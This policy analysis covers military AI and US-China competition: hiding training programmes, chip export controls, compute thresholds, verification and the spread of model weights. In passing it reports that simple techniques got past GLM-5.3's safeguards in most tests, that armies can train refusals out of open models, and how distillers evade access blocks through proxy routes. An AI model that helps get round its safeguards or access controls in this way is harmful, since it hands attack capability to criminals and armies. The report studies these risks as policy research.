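| Chips | 100,000 H100s, or fewer newer chips | Sales records reveal most owners, but not all |
| Electricity | 130 megawatts | Visible on a public grid; less so with a private power plant |
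| Building | A large hall with heavy cooling | Usually visible from space, unless underground or underwater |
| Staff | Probably hundreds of specialists | Leaks, spies and gaps in the job market |
| Data | Trillions of tokens, mostly public text | Hardly visible |

Chips leave the best paper trail because very few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch had traced 15.7 million to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would identify the owners of many of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. That would be more than enough to train one frontier model, but it is the most a secret programme could have, and the chips may well belong to hundreds of small firms.

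Cooling equipment usually reveals a large data centre. One with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and fits into roughly 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large chillers that are rare on buildings of that size. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones, though the sample was small. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles a hospital's, and 100 chips fit into a shipping container. Epoch AI also looks for rows of backup generators and a nearby substation.

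A determined state could hide more. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents, although they consider the upper end difficult. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, within the range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers. A state could therefore power them without using the public grid. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a data centre of this size could operate underwater, but that satellites watching shipyards and cable-laying vessels would probably detect its construction or maintenance. An underground site would be much easier to service than an underwater one. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, add that data centres need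 many specialised parts besides chips, so suppliers' records could also reveal a hidden one.

An American agency could more easily hide a programme from the public, because it wouldn't need a secret building. The NSA's data centre in Utah is publicly known and has a power supply of about 65 megawatts. If the agency refitted the site, it could run about 50,000 H100s there, enough to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about two months. An agency could also rent part of a commercial data centre. 404 Media quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it. Epoch AI also finds that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to the frontier developers, so there is plenty to rent. However, the cloud company's staff with security clearances would know that a government customer was using tens of thousands of chips at once.

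The people who train a frontier model may be harder to hide than the machines they use. In an older study of frontier models, Epoch AI found that research staff accounted for 29–49% of development costs and energy for 2–6%. These specialists mostly work for a few companies that pay far more than a government can. Unit 8200, Israel's surveillance unit, made little progress on its language model until reservists arrived from such companies.

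A secret AI programme would be harder to hide than the Manhattan Project, because it would have to outbid some of the world's richest companies for chips and researchers, and those companies would notice. The Manhattan Project had no commercial rivals for enriched uranium. It employed more than 100,000 people, and the American public did not learn its purpose until the bombing of Hiroshima. Even so, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed in 1942 that the United States was working on a bomb, because American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission.

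Data is the easiest part to conceal. An agency can copy much of the public web without attracting attention and add its own intercepts. But it would lack the feedback showing where a model fails, which OpenAI gets from around a billion users.

### Secret leads in cryptography

The best historical argument that an intelligence agency could hold a secret lead comes from cryptography. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, wrote that two people could exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key, but he did not know how to do it. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined the agency, found a method based on prime numbers. Anyone can multiply two large primes, but nobody knows a practical way to recover them from the product on an ordinary computer. The receiver can therefore publish the product, which others use to encrypt messages,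 and keep secret the primes needed to decrypt them. Cocks later said the idea had taken him about half an hour. His colleague Malcolm Williamson found a second method the following year. American academics published equivalent methods in 1976 and 1977, and GCHQ did not reveal its earlier work until 1997.

The second case involves a company, IBM, which in the 1970s designed the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES). Its team discovered an attack now known as differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then studies how the differences pass through the cipher to work out the key. The NSA already knew about the attack. IBM strengthened DES against it and, at the agency's request, kept the reason secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the technique around 1990 and found that it broke several other ciphers easily, while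 DES held up surprisingly well. In 1994 Don Coppersmith of IBM confirmed that the design team had known about the attack in 1974.

Secret research stayed ahead of public research for three years in one case and about 16 in the other. The NSA could also read everything outsiders published without showing them any of its own work. A secret AI laboratory today can likewise use every public paper as well as its own discoveries.

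The analogy is weaker when it comes to resources. Cocks needed half an hour and could check his idea by mathematical proof. Researchers today have to train a language model to learn whether a new network design improves it, and a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Civilians also did hardly any research on cryptography in 1973, whereas companies now employ most of the leading AI specialists and can test ideas on far more chips than any known government laboratory.

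It still holds for a discovery that greatly reduces the computation needed. In experiments with small networks, Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer needed up to 29 times less computation than the leading earlier design to reach the same accuracy. If an agency found another improvement of that size and it held at full scale, a model that now takes 10^26 operations would need only about 100,000 chip-days. A thousand H100s could train it in just over three months. They would draw about one megawatt, too little for the satellite methods to pick out.

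Such an idea could come from a small team, as in cryptography. The agency would still need computing power to find it among many ideas that fail, and its lead would last only until a company made the same discovery and applied it with a thousand times as many chips. A company could also make the discovery and keep it secret at a government's request, as happened with DES. The method would then come from a company but be missing from the public record.

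### What the alarm over Mythos implies

Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software flaws, appeared soon after the Pentagon had banned the company's products. The Philadelphia Inquirer quoted a former official as saying that "panic set in" at the prospect of losing it. The Defense Department, the CIA and the NSA had already spent billions on AI but had done little to anticipate what Mythos could do. The NSA kept using it despite the ban.

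This would be surprising if a better secret model existed for the same task. An agency that had one might still want to study Mythos, because rivals could soon have something similar, but it would have little reason to panic.

A rough calculation shows how much the alarm should count. Suppose an observer had put the chance of a superior secret model at 10%. If the model existed, the observer might expect public signs of alarm 20% of the time, since some officials would not know about it and others might be pretending. If it did not exist, the figure might be 80%. The revised probability is:

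(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 3%

Although the inputs are guesses, they show that the inference is useful but not decisive. Someone who thinks alarm would be equally likely either way has no reason to change their estimate.

There are good reasons to move closer to that position. Intelligence agencies restrict knowledge of their most valuable programmes to very few people, so a senior official could sincerely panic over a gap that a secret model had already filled. An agency might also keep its best model out of routine work, because each use risks exposing what the model can do. A commercial model is safer for that work, and an intrusion carried out with one is harder to attribute to the agency if detected. The officials who spoke to reporters also wanted to keep Mythos, so they had reason to exaggerate the loss.

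However, the NSA was using Mythos for some of its central tasks, for which it would want its best tools. The shortage of chips on classified networks in May does not suggest a large hidden reserve either, though a secret programme might have been given chips first.

The inference applies only to the United States in mid-2026 and to finding software flaws. It is weak evidence about a secret model for another task, such as analysing sonar recordings, which would need far fewer chips. It also does not rule out early government access to a company's unreleased models. In August the administration told the largest developers that the government would review new models. If those reviews take place before release, officials will see some models before the public does, although the models will still be commercial.

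PLA units ask for commercial models. China also has far fewer advanced chips than the United States, so it would probably need to use computation much more efficiently to train a secret model ahead of the American frontier.

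## Restricting chips and training compute

The PLA builds its language systems on models from Chinese companies, so the United States can try to weaken those systems by limiting the companies' access to chips. With fewer chips, developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek train less capable models, which leaves the PLA with weaker models to adapt. US officials have tightened controls on AI chips since October 2022, with some reversals. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the newest rule, describes the aim as limiting Chinese companies' access to the computing power that frontier models need, for both military and civilian purposes.

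This reasoning depends on military and commercial AI systems using the same methods. If the PLA had a secret network design that needed far less computation than commercial ones, it could manage without most of the chips, and the controls would mainly hurt China's companies.

Having fewer chips makes a developer's models worse, but less than proportionally. The avoidable part of a language model's error is roughly inversely proportional to the sixth root of training compute, so a developer with a tenth of a rival's training compute has about 1.5 times the avoidable error. A shortage also limits how much people can use a finished model, because developers need the same chips to train new models, run experiments and answer users.

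The effect of chip restrictions on military systems is less certain than their effect on commercial models. A year-old model may fill in medical records about as well as the newest one but be much worse at finding software flaws. The Chinese government can also give its armed forces priority access to scarce chips, in which case companies and their customers would face the shortage first.

### American chips in PLA notices

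McFaul and Bresnick argue that American chips help the PLA indirectly, through the models that Chinese companies train on them, and directly, when military units buy or rent the chips.

The indirect route from US-designed chips to the PLA is easy to document. DeepSeek trained its models on these chips, and PLA units ask for DeepSeek by name. The PLA already has those models, so new chip controls can affect only models that Chinese companies have not yet trained.

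For the direct route, the researchers cite hundreds of notices from 2023 to 2026 with requests for advanced American AI hardware, and they describe three.

| Date | Request | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 10 million core hours on a supercomputer, from a supplier that can also provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips | Not stated |
| May 2025 | Sixteen H100s | Research on infrared and electromagnetic signatures with DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B |
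| July 2025 | A server with H20s | Simulating a "demonstration and verification system" |

Sixteen H100s are well suited to adapting an existing model, though they could not train a frontier one. DeepSeek-70B's weights take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. An H100 typically has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two chips can run the model. Fine-tuning all of its parameters takes more memory, because ordinary training software keeps about 16 bytes for each one: the weight itself, its latest correction and running averages of earlier corrections. That comes to 1,120 gigabytes, which fits in the 1,280 gigabytes that sixteen H100s provide. The laboratory may have chosen sixteen chips for this reason, or simply because two standard servers hold that many.

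The supercomputer request is smaller than it sounds. A core hour usually means an hour on one core of an ordinary processor, so 10 million core hours would keep about 1,100 cores busy for a year. The unit may mainly have wanted to run conventional simulations. The rental method is more interesting than the amount of computing, because a PLA unit that rents A100s through a supplier doesn't have to import them.

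Direct purchases on this scale are tiny compared with commercial ones. Even 500 orders of sixteen chips would total 8,000 chips, less than 1% of the number the US government licensed for Chinese companies in six months. If American chips strengthen the PLA, they probably do so mostly through those Chinese companies' models.

### Jensen Huang's reply

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of the security risk, and that China does not need them to build its military.

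Some of the evidence supports Huang. Many of the notices that McFaul and Bresnick reviewed require domestic technology, and Beijing has issued guidance to limit Chinese AI laboratories' use of foreign chips. DataExa's military model, Tianji, runs on Huawei hardware. But PLA units probably would not have published hundreds of requests for American chips if they were unwilling to use them. They may distrust those chips in a command network but still want them in a laboratory, where a hidden fault would do less harm.

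Even if Huang is right about direct purchases, the PLA can still benefit indirectly from Nvidia's chips. A company can train a model on them and publish the weights, and the PLA can then run the model on Huawei's chips without having to trust American hardware.

Nvidia profits from sales to China, so Huang is not neutral. But McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that the notices do not show how many American chips the PLA uses, so Huang's claim about reliance remains untested.

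### The rules in December 2026

US policy has changed direction several times. In April 2025, the Trump administration blocked sales of one of the last AI chips Nvidia could still sell in China. President Trump allowed the sales again in July, after meeting with Huang, in return for a share of the revenue. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, told the New York Times that the Trump administration's approach to export controls had been "incoherent".

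In December 2025 the administration opened a way to license sales to China of the H200, which has the same peak speed as the H100 and more memory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee made the licence records public in November 2026 through *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Companies had asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, had approved about a quarter of them. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals.

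According to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. If Alibaba's chips were all H200s, they could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 39 days. Both companies are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, though BIS approved some buyers' licences before the Pentagon listed those buyers. A licence can forbid Alibaba from passing the chips to the PLA, but the PLA could still use a model that Alibaba trained on them and published.

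Far fewer chips seem to have arrived than were approved. The records, which cover December 2025 to May 2026, are labeled "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). In July, Kessler told Congress that H200 exports to China had so far been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026).

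China's government was also restricting imports of H200 chips. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that Beijing had begun to let ByteDance and Tencent import limited numbers. Most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. The number of chips that reach China therefore depends on both governments' decisions, so it is hard to say how much American controls achieve by themselves.

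#### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can rent chips in a foreign data centre and send its data and code over the internet. ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian article that cites the South China Morning Post, puts China's remote access to foreign computing at the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

That forecast came out in October, shortly before the US government restricted the practice with a rule that took effect on November 19. BIS (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and ordered the rule. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to give "significant" computing power to companies that have their headquarters, or a parent company, in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

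The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on:

TPP of an H100 ≈ 990 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The limit therefore equals about 760 H100s. A training run of 10^26 operations would take more than ten years on that many chips, so a Chinese developer cannot train a frontier model without exceeding the limit. But 760 H100s could reproduce the training of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from 2022, in about three weeks, and could fine-tune a larger model.

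Data centres that operate as a linked system count as one, so a provider can't avoid the limit by dividing a large cluster on paper. Providers that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements are contestable. BIS is taking comments until January 19.

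The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk that buyers will pass them on to China. Customers with US headquarters are exempt, but exporters must report the sales. BIS also formally withdrew most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that it had stopped enforcing in 2025. In the meantime, some American companies had concluded that they could freely sell advanced chips to some Chinese firms operating outside China.

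#### Smuggling and the pending bills

Licences do not stop buyers who lie about where the chips are going. US prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer based in Singapore, helped smuggle Nvidia products to China, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The House committee alleges that Nvidia asked to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" for some of its licensed sales.

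On December 9, Congress was close to passing three export-control bills as part of the annual defence policy bill:

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of chips on the level of Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months |
| Chip Security Act | Make it harder to divert exported chips; the version introduced in 2025 required a way to check a chip's location |
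| Match Act | Tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, such as the machines of the Dutch company ASML |

Faisal (2026) explains in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the administration could continue to license the H200, which is one generation older than Blackwell, case by case. The Match Act may matter most in the long run, because Huawei's ability to replace Nvidia's chips depends on the equipment its manufacturers can get. Lawmakers removed a similar measure from the 2025 defence bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support.

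### The effect on China's computing capacity

Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China by AI computing capacity. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images and public documents to estimate that it has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. They expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028.

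A lack of electricity does not seem to be the cause. The Horinger campus can supply up to 286 megawatts to its AI equipment, nearly a quarter of the power of Colossus 2. Huawei's chips therefore seem to do much less work per megawatt, although the comparison is inexact because the figure for Colossus 2 may include cooling.

Horinger has only seven percent of Colossus 2's computing power, but that is still equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. It would be enough for a run of 10^26 operations in about four weeks if training on Huawei's chips were as efficient as on Nvidia's. American controls have therefore not prevented China from training at that scale. They seem to have limited how often its companies can do so and how many experiments they can run first.

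Huawei cannot yet make up for the missing imports. It makes fewer chips than Nvidia, and each one is slower. Somala and Bye (2026) multiply these two disadvantages in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* and expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. Huawei plans to improve its chips, connect more of them into a single system and develop better software for them. Somala and Bye think it will make substantial progress by 2030 but is unlikely to catch up, because export controls restrict its most important means of growth.

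Chinese companies are nevertheless switching to domestic chips. According to McFaul and Bresnick, Zhipu reportedly trains language models on Huawei's chips, while DeepSeek and Alibaba have promised to use more domestic chips to run theirs. James writes that Chinese chips had already taken over the domestic market by the time the H200 arrived. Export controls probably helped Huawei win these customers. Their orders pay for better chips, and their engineers find faults in Huawei's software. Developers that have moved their training to Huawei's chips are also less exposed to future American restrictions.

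China's models are closer to the frontier than its hardware is. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. At that pace, a developer with 7% of the leader's computing power would be nearly two years behind in hardware. US experts cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer think China is perhaps six months or less behind in models but probably years behind in making advanced chips.

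Several things could explain the difference. Chinese companies rent chips abroad, and they can learn from what American developers have already tried. They also train on the outputs of American models, which takes far less computation than developing the same abilities independently. Comparing Horinger with one exceptional data centre may also exaggerate the gap between the two countries' developers.

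Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be without the controls, so estimating their effect on the PLA requires judgement. A delay of several months matters in hacking, where a new model can find software flaws that an older one missed. It matters less for translation and paperwork, especially if a PLA unit needs months to install a new model anyway.

### What limits on compute miss

Adapting a finished model takes very little computation. EdgeRunner AI went through its 1.6 million records ten times when it fine-tuned OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which uses only about 3.6 billion of its parameters for any one token. If the average record had 300 tokens, the model processed this much text:

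D = 1,600,000 × 300 × 10 = 4.8 billion tokens

The usual rule for training compute then gives:

6ND = 6 × (3.6 × 10^9) × (4.8 × 10^9) ≈ 1.0 × 10^20 operations

That is about a millionth of 10^26. The record length is an assumption, but even records ten times as long would raise the figure to only a hundred-thousandth of 10^26. The table shows how long this and other military projects would take on the sixteen H100s that the PLA laboratory requested, if the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed.

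| Project | Operations | Share of 10^26 | Time on sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a dogfighting policy with 700,000 parameters on a trillion examples | 4 × 10^18 | 1 in 24 million | 11 minutes |
| Fine-tune gpt-oss-20b as above | 1 × 10^20 | 1 in a million | 4.5 hours |
| Repeat the fine-tuning 40 times to find good settings | 4 × 10^21 | 1 in 24,000 | 8 days |
| Train Qwen-32B further on 200 billion tokens of intercepted speech | 4 × 10^22 | 1 in 2,600 | 10 weeks |
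| Train a frontier model from scratch | 1 × 10^26 | 1 | 500 years |

Real projects would take longer, because small fine-tuning jobs often use chips less efficiently and a dogfighting policy also needs a simulator, which may take more computing power than the network. Even if every project took ten times as long, a laboratory could finish all but the last two within three months.

These are some of the most clearly military uses of AI in the published record. The 200 billion tokens in the table are roughly what Unit 8200 may have collected in Arabic. The Chinese radar model SARATR-X needed only eight gaming graphics cards for pretraining. A government that controls chips in quantities of 100,000 has little influence over such small projects, and sixteen chips are far easier to smuggle than 100,000.

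US controls on AI chips mainly cover powerful data-centre chips, so they don't cover the chips in drones and missiles. An H100 has a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,800, while the Nvidia Jetson module from the Russian cruise missile would score below 1,000. Lowering the limit enough to cover such modules would require regulators to license parts for a large share of the world's civilian robots.

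Chip controls therefore restrict the most general and compute-intensive systems, such as a model that can find unknown flaws in any software. They have little effect on specialised systems, for which data and engineers are scarcer than chips.

### The objection to compute thresholds

A compute threshold applies special rules to any model trained with more than a set number of operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report to the government if they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California lawmakers adopted the 10^26 threshold later that year.

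Khlaaf and colleagues object in a 2024 paper that these thresholds leave out the military systems that countries already use. They argue that computation is a poor measure of what a model can do, because developers have reproduced the abilities of large models with much less of it. Armed forces can also obtain narrow models that do a particular job better than a general one. When the paper appeared, hardly any model had reached 10^26 operations, so the order exempted almost all military use of foundation models from its reporting rules.

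A defender of compute thresholds can reply that they target the base model. EdgeRunner AI's fine-tuning needed so little computation because OpenAI had already trained the network to read, reason and write. A government that supervises the developer of a powerful base model can require safety tests or limit its release before anyone adapts it. It can also add the computation used in later training to that of the original run, as California does, so that no one avoids the threshold by splitting training into stages.

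This reply is convincing for the largest models but fails for EdgeRunner AI's. The base model, gpt-oss-20b, has 3.6 billion active parameters, so OpenAI would have had to train it on about 4,600 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. That is more than 600 times as many tokens as Instella-MoE was pretrained on, so the base model was almost certainly far below the threshold too. DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters, would have needed 450 trillion tokens. A threshold of 10^26 operations would therefore have missed the family of models that PLA units request most often.

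A lower compute threshold for military models, like the 10^23 operations set for biology, would not solve the problem. EdgeRunner AI's fine-tuning used about a thousandth of that. A threshold low enough to catch it would also cover huge numbers of ordinary business and university projects.

Khlaaf and colleagues nevertheless go too far when they say that thresholds "falsely correlate" computation with ability. In models of the same generation, more training compute reliably reduces error. The relationship weakens over time, as developers find ways to get the same result with less compute. A fixed threshold therefore works best as an early warning, because it flags the first model with a dangerous ability but misses models that reach the same ability with less compute a year or two later. Khlaaf and colleagues' point that hardly any model crosses the threshold is also out of date, since the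 largest runs of 2026 have probably used several times 10^26 operations.

### Whether inspectors could recognise a military training run

If governments agreed to limit military AI but not civilian AI, inspectors would have to tell the two apart. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors distinguished similar-looking missiles under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons that came through the casing.

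Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory, point out that such checks rely on physical measurements that both sides can repeat. AI has no equivalent measurements. Researchers are trying to infer what a network has learned by studying its weights, but their methods do not yet give results that all experts would accept.

Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre and measure how much power it draws and for how long. From this they can estimate the size of a training run but not its purpose. Pretraining for a military model may be identical to pretraining for a commercial one if the developer adds the military material only during fine-tuning.

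Inspectors would learn more from the training data. The developer could save copies of the weights at intervals and give inspectors the data used between two of those copies. The inspectors would repeat that stretch of training and check whether they got nearly the same weights. This could show that a declared run used the declared data. But developers regard their data and weights as trade secrets, and an army would be even less willing to show its own to a rival.

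Even perfect inspection of every large training run would miss later fine-tuning. A state could let inspectors watch it train a civilian model, then copy the weights to two office servers with sixteen chips between them and fine-tune the model on military data in less than a day. To rule this out, inspectors would have to account for every group of sixteen chips in the country. Satellite methods begin to miss data centres with fewer than about 10,000 chips.

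Inspectors could instead test what the finished model can do. But GPT-5, a commercial product, did about as well as EdgeRunner AI's military model on general military questions, so a test of military knowledge would flag both or neither. Testing could reveal a dangerous ability, such as finding unknown software flaws, but not whether the developer wanted that ability for war.

An agreement could more realistically limit the size of all training runs, whatever their purpose. Inspectors could check such a limit by counting chips and measuring power use. But the limit would restrict OpenAI and Alibaba as much as any army, and governments that see commercial AI as a source of wealth would be reluctant to accept it. The nuclear powers did not face this problem with missiles, which they could limit without restricting a profitable civilian industry.

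Fujimoto and Benz also discuss confidence-building measures, through which states share information about their military AI without agreeing to limits. These measures need less verification, but a state can leave out its most important projects. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that by August 2026 some Chinese officials had privately begun to discuss AI arms control, though nobody knew how it might work. Evan Medeiros, a former National Security Council official, said the Chinese officials appeared more interested in this than in talks on nuclear weapons or missile defence.

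## Restricting model weights, model outputs and military data

Chip controls can slow a company that trains frontier models, but an army can still acquire a model that someone else has trained. It can download or steal the weights, train its own model on the outputs, or use the model through a customer account. For sensors and weapons, military data may be more useful to it than any commercial model. Governments and companies have tried to restrict access to all of these.

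### Open-weight releases

A military unit that downloads an open-weight model can train away its refusals, and the developer cannot recall the file. How much other states gain from this depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes the score of an open-weight model on an index of general ability and looks for the first public closed model that reached it. The number of days since that model's release is the gap. Hacking ability has its own measurements, from Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, and from the UK's AI Security Institute in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

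| Ability | Open-weight model | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 93 days | Raschka |
| General, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo (best US model) | 177 days | Raschka |
| Hacking, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 (China) | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Hacking, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (China) | 4–7 months | AISI |

Raschka counts the days up to December 3. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind and Amazon Ergo 175 days behind when their weights came out. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A government with access to unreleased models could therefore have a longer lead.

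The best open-weight model is Chinese, and American rules on publication do not apply to it. If US companies stopped publishing weights, the PLA would lose access only to models that trail Chinese ones by about three months. American firms such as EdgeRunner AI, which built its military model on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, would lose more. A ban on open weights would have made more sense in 2024, when PLA researchers were still building ChatBIT on Meta's Llama. According to Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026), Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

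Hacking is the strongest argument for limiting the publication of model weights. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 can build complete software attacks by itself. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, but other groups also rate the model highly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. This cost about $1,000 for each of six releases. The weak safeguards matter mainly for criminals and small groups, because an army with its own engineers could remove stronger ones.

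### Theft and the weight-control rule of January 2025

Outsiders cannot download an unreleased model or train on its outputs, so they would have to steal it. An article in The Cipher Brief argued that this makes unreleased American models attractive to China, and that the Chinese military would probably use any it obtained.

A model's weights are a large file, but their size alone does not prevent theft. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes, which a thief could copy in 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. A developer can make this much harder by limiting how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights. At 1 megabyte a second, copying the same file would take 23 days. Such a limit is practical because the answers to users' questions are only text, which requires little bandwidth.

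Each additional copy of a model's weights gives attackers another target. When a company delivers a model to a classified network, a cloud provider and often a contractor also have to protect the weights. An enemy can also recover a small model's weights from a crashed drone.

In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule introduced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted published weights and closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS has since withdrawn most of it.

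The control was therefore never tested. It would have worked best against lawful transfers, such as a company installing its model in a foreign data centre. A licence requirement does not stop theft, although the rule did attach security conditions to some sites abroad. The rule sensibly exempted models that open-weight models had overtaken, since there is little point in guarding a model when anyone can download its equal. But the exemption also limited what the rule could achieve. If regulators had measured power by Raschka's index, the control would now protect only about the last three months of progress.

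### Licences that forbid military use

Some developers publish weights but prohibit military use in the licence. Meta's terms for Llama prohibited it when PLA researchers used the model for ChatBIT. Meta called that use unauthorised after it became public in November 2024, and in the same month opened Llama to US defence agencies and their contractors.

Chinese developers have used similar clauses. DeepSeek's first licence for V3 prohibited military use "in any way", and an early licence for ChatGLM excluded military purposes. Yet the arms maker Norinco's research academy patented an intelligence model based on ChatGLM. The academy may have had permission or used a version with different licence terms. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which has no military exclusion, and PLA units began asking for DeepSeek models the following month.

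A developer can't see what happens on an air-gapped network, and Meta would have little hope of winning a lawsuit against the PLA in a Chinese court. Licence clauses that ban military use have more effect on American contractors, which can be sued and whose customers check licences. These clauses also conflict with the usual meaning of open source, because the definition that Mozilla reproduces forbids a licence from discriminating against any "fields of endeavor", which would include warfare.

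### How distillation passes on abilities

Distillation transfers a model's behaviour from a "teacher" to a "student" without the weights. In its classic form, the student learns from the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token:

loss = −Σ p_teacher(token) × log p_student(token)

Suppose the teacher is completing a sentence about a vehicle and gives "tank" a probability of 60%, "truck" 30% and "bus" 10%. Someone who holds the teacher's weights can train the student on all three probabilities. A customer of a closed model usually gets only the finished text, which in most cases says "tank". The customer can still distil the model, but each answer gives the student less information.

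Carefully chosen answers can make up for some of this. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters article based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them. They assembled 10,750 examples in two languages and used them to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further.

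Military researchers do the same. An earlier Reuters review, carried in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), covered more than 80 papers and patents, including research from the Jamestown Foundation. PLA Unit 96941, which works on intelligence and cyber warfare, used GPT-3.5 to summarise software code and trained a Chinese model on the summaries. It could then run that model inside military networks. The researchers considered outside models unsuitable for classified material, but any code they gave GPT-3.5 left their network for OpenAI's servers. They may have used less sensitive code for the training examples.

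Some of the cases in that review probably have little to do with American companies. In 2024 researchers at NUDT, the military university, used distillation to shrink an image model to fit on a drone. The Academy of Military Science also used distillation for target recognition in a simulated operation at sea. Engineers often use their own larger model as the teacher for such work, in which case restrictions on ChatGPT would not stop them.

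Distillation is legal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use limit or forbid using their models' output to build competing models. Anthropic also refuses commercial access to Claude to customers in China and to firms that the Chinese government controls. These restrictions are contractual, and customers can lie about who they are.

### The American accusations of September 2026

In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai). The agencies write that the companies took billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok in millions of exchanges, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

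According to the advisory, the companies spread their requests across cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations", which hide customers' locations. Teams of developers shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk. Software switched to another route when one was blocked.

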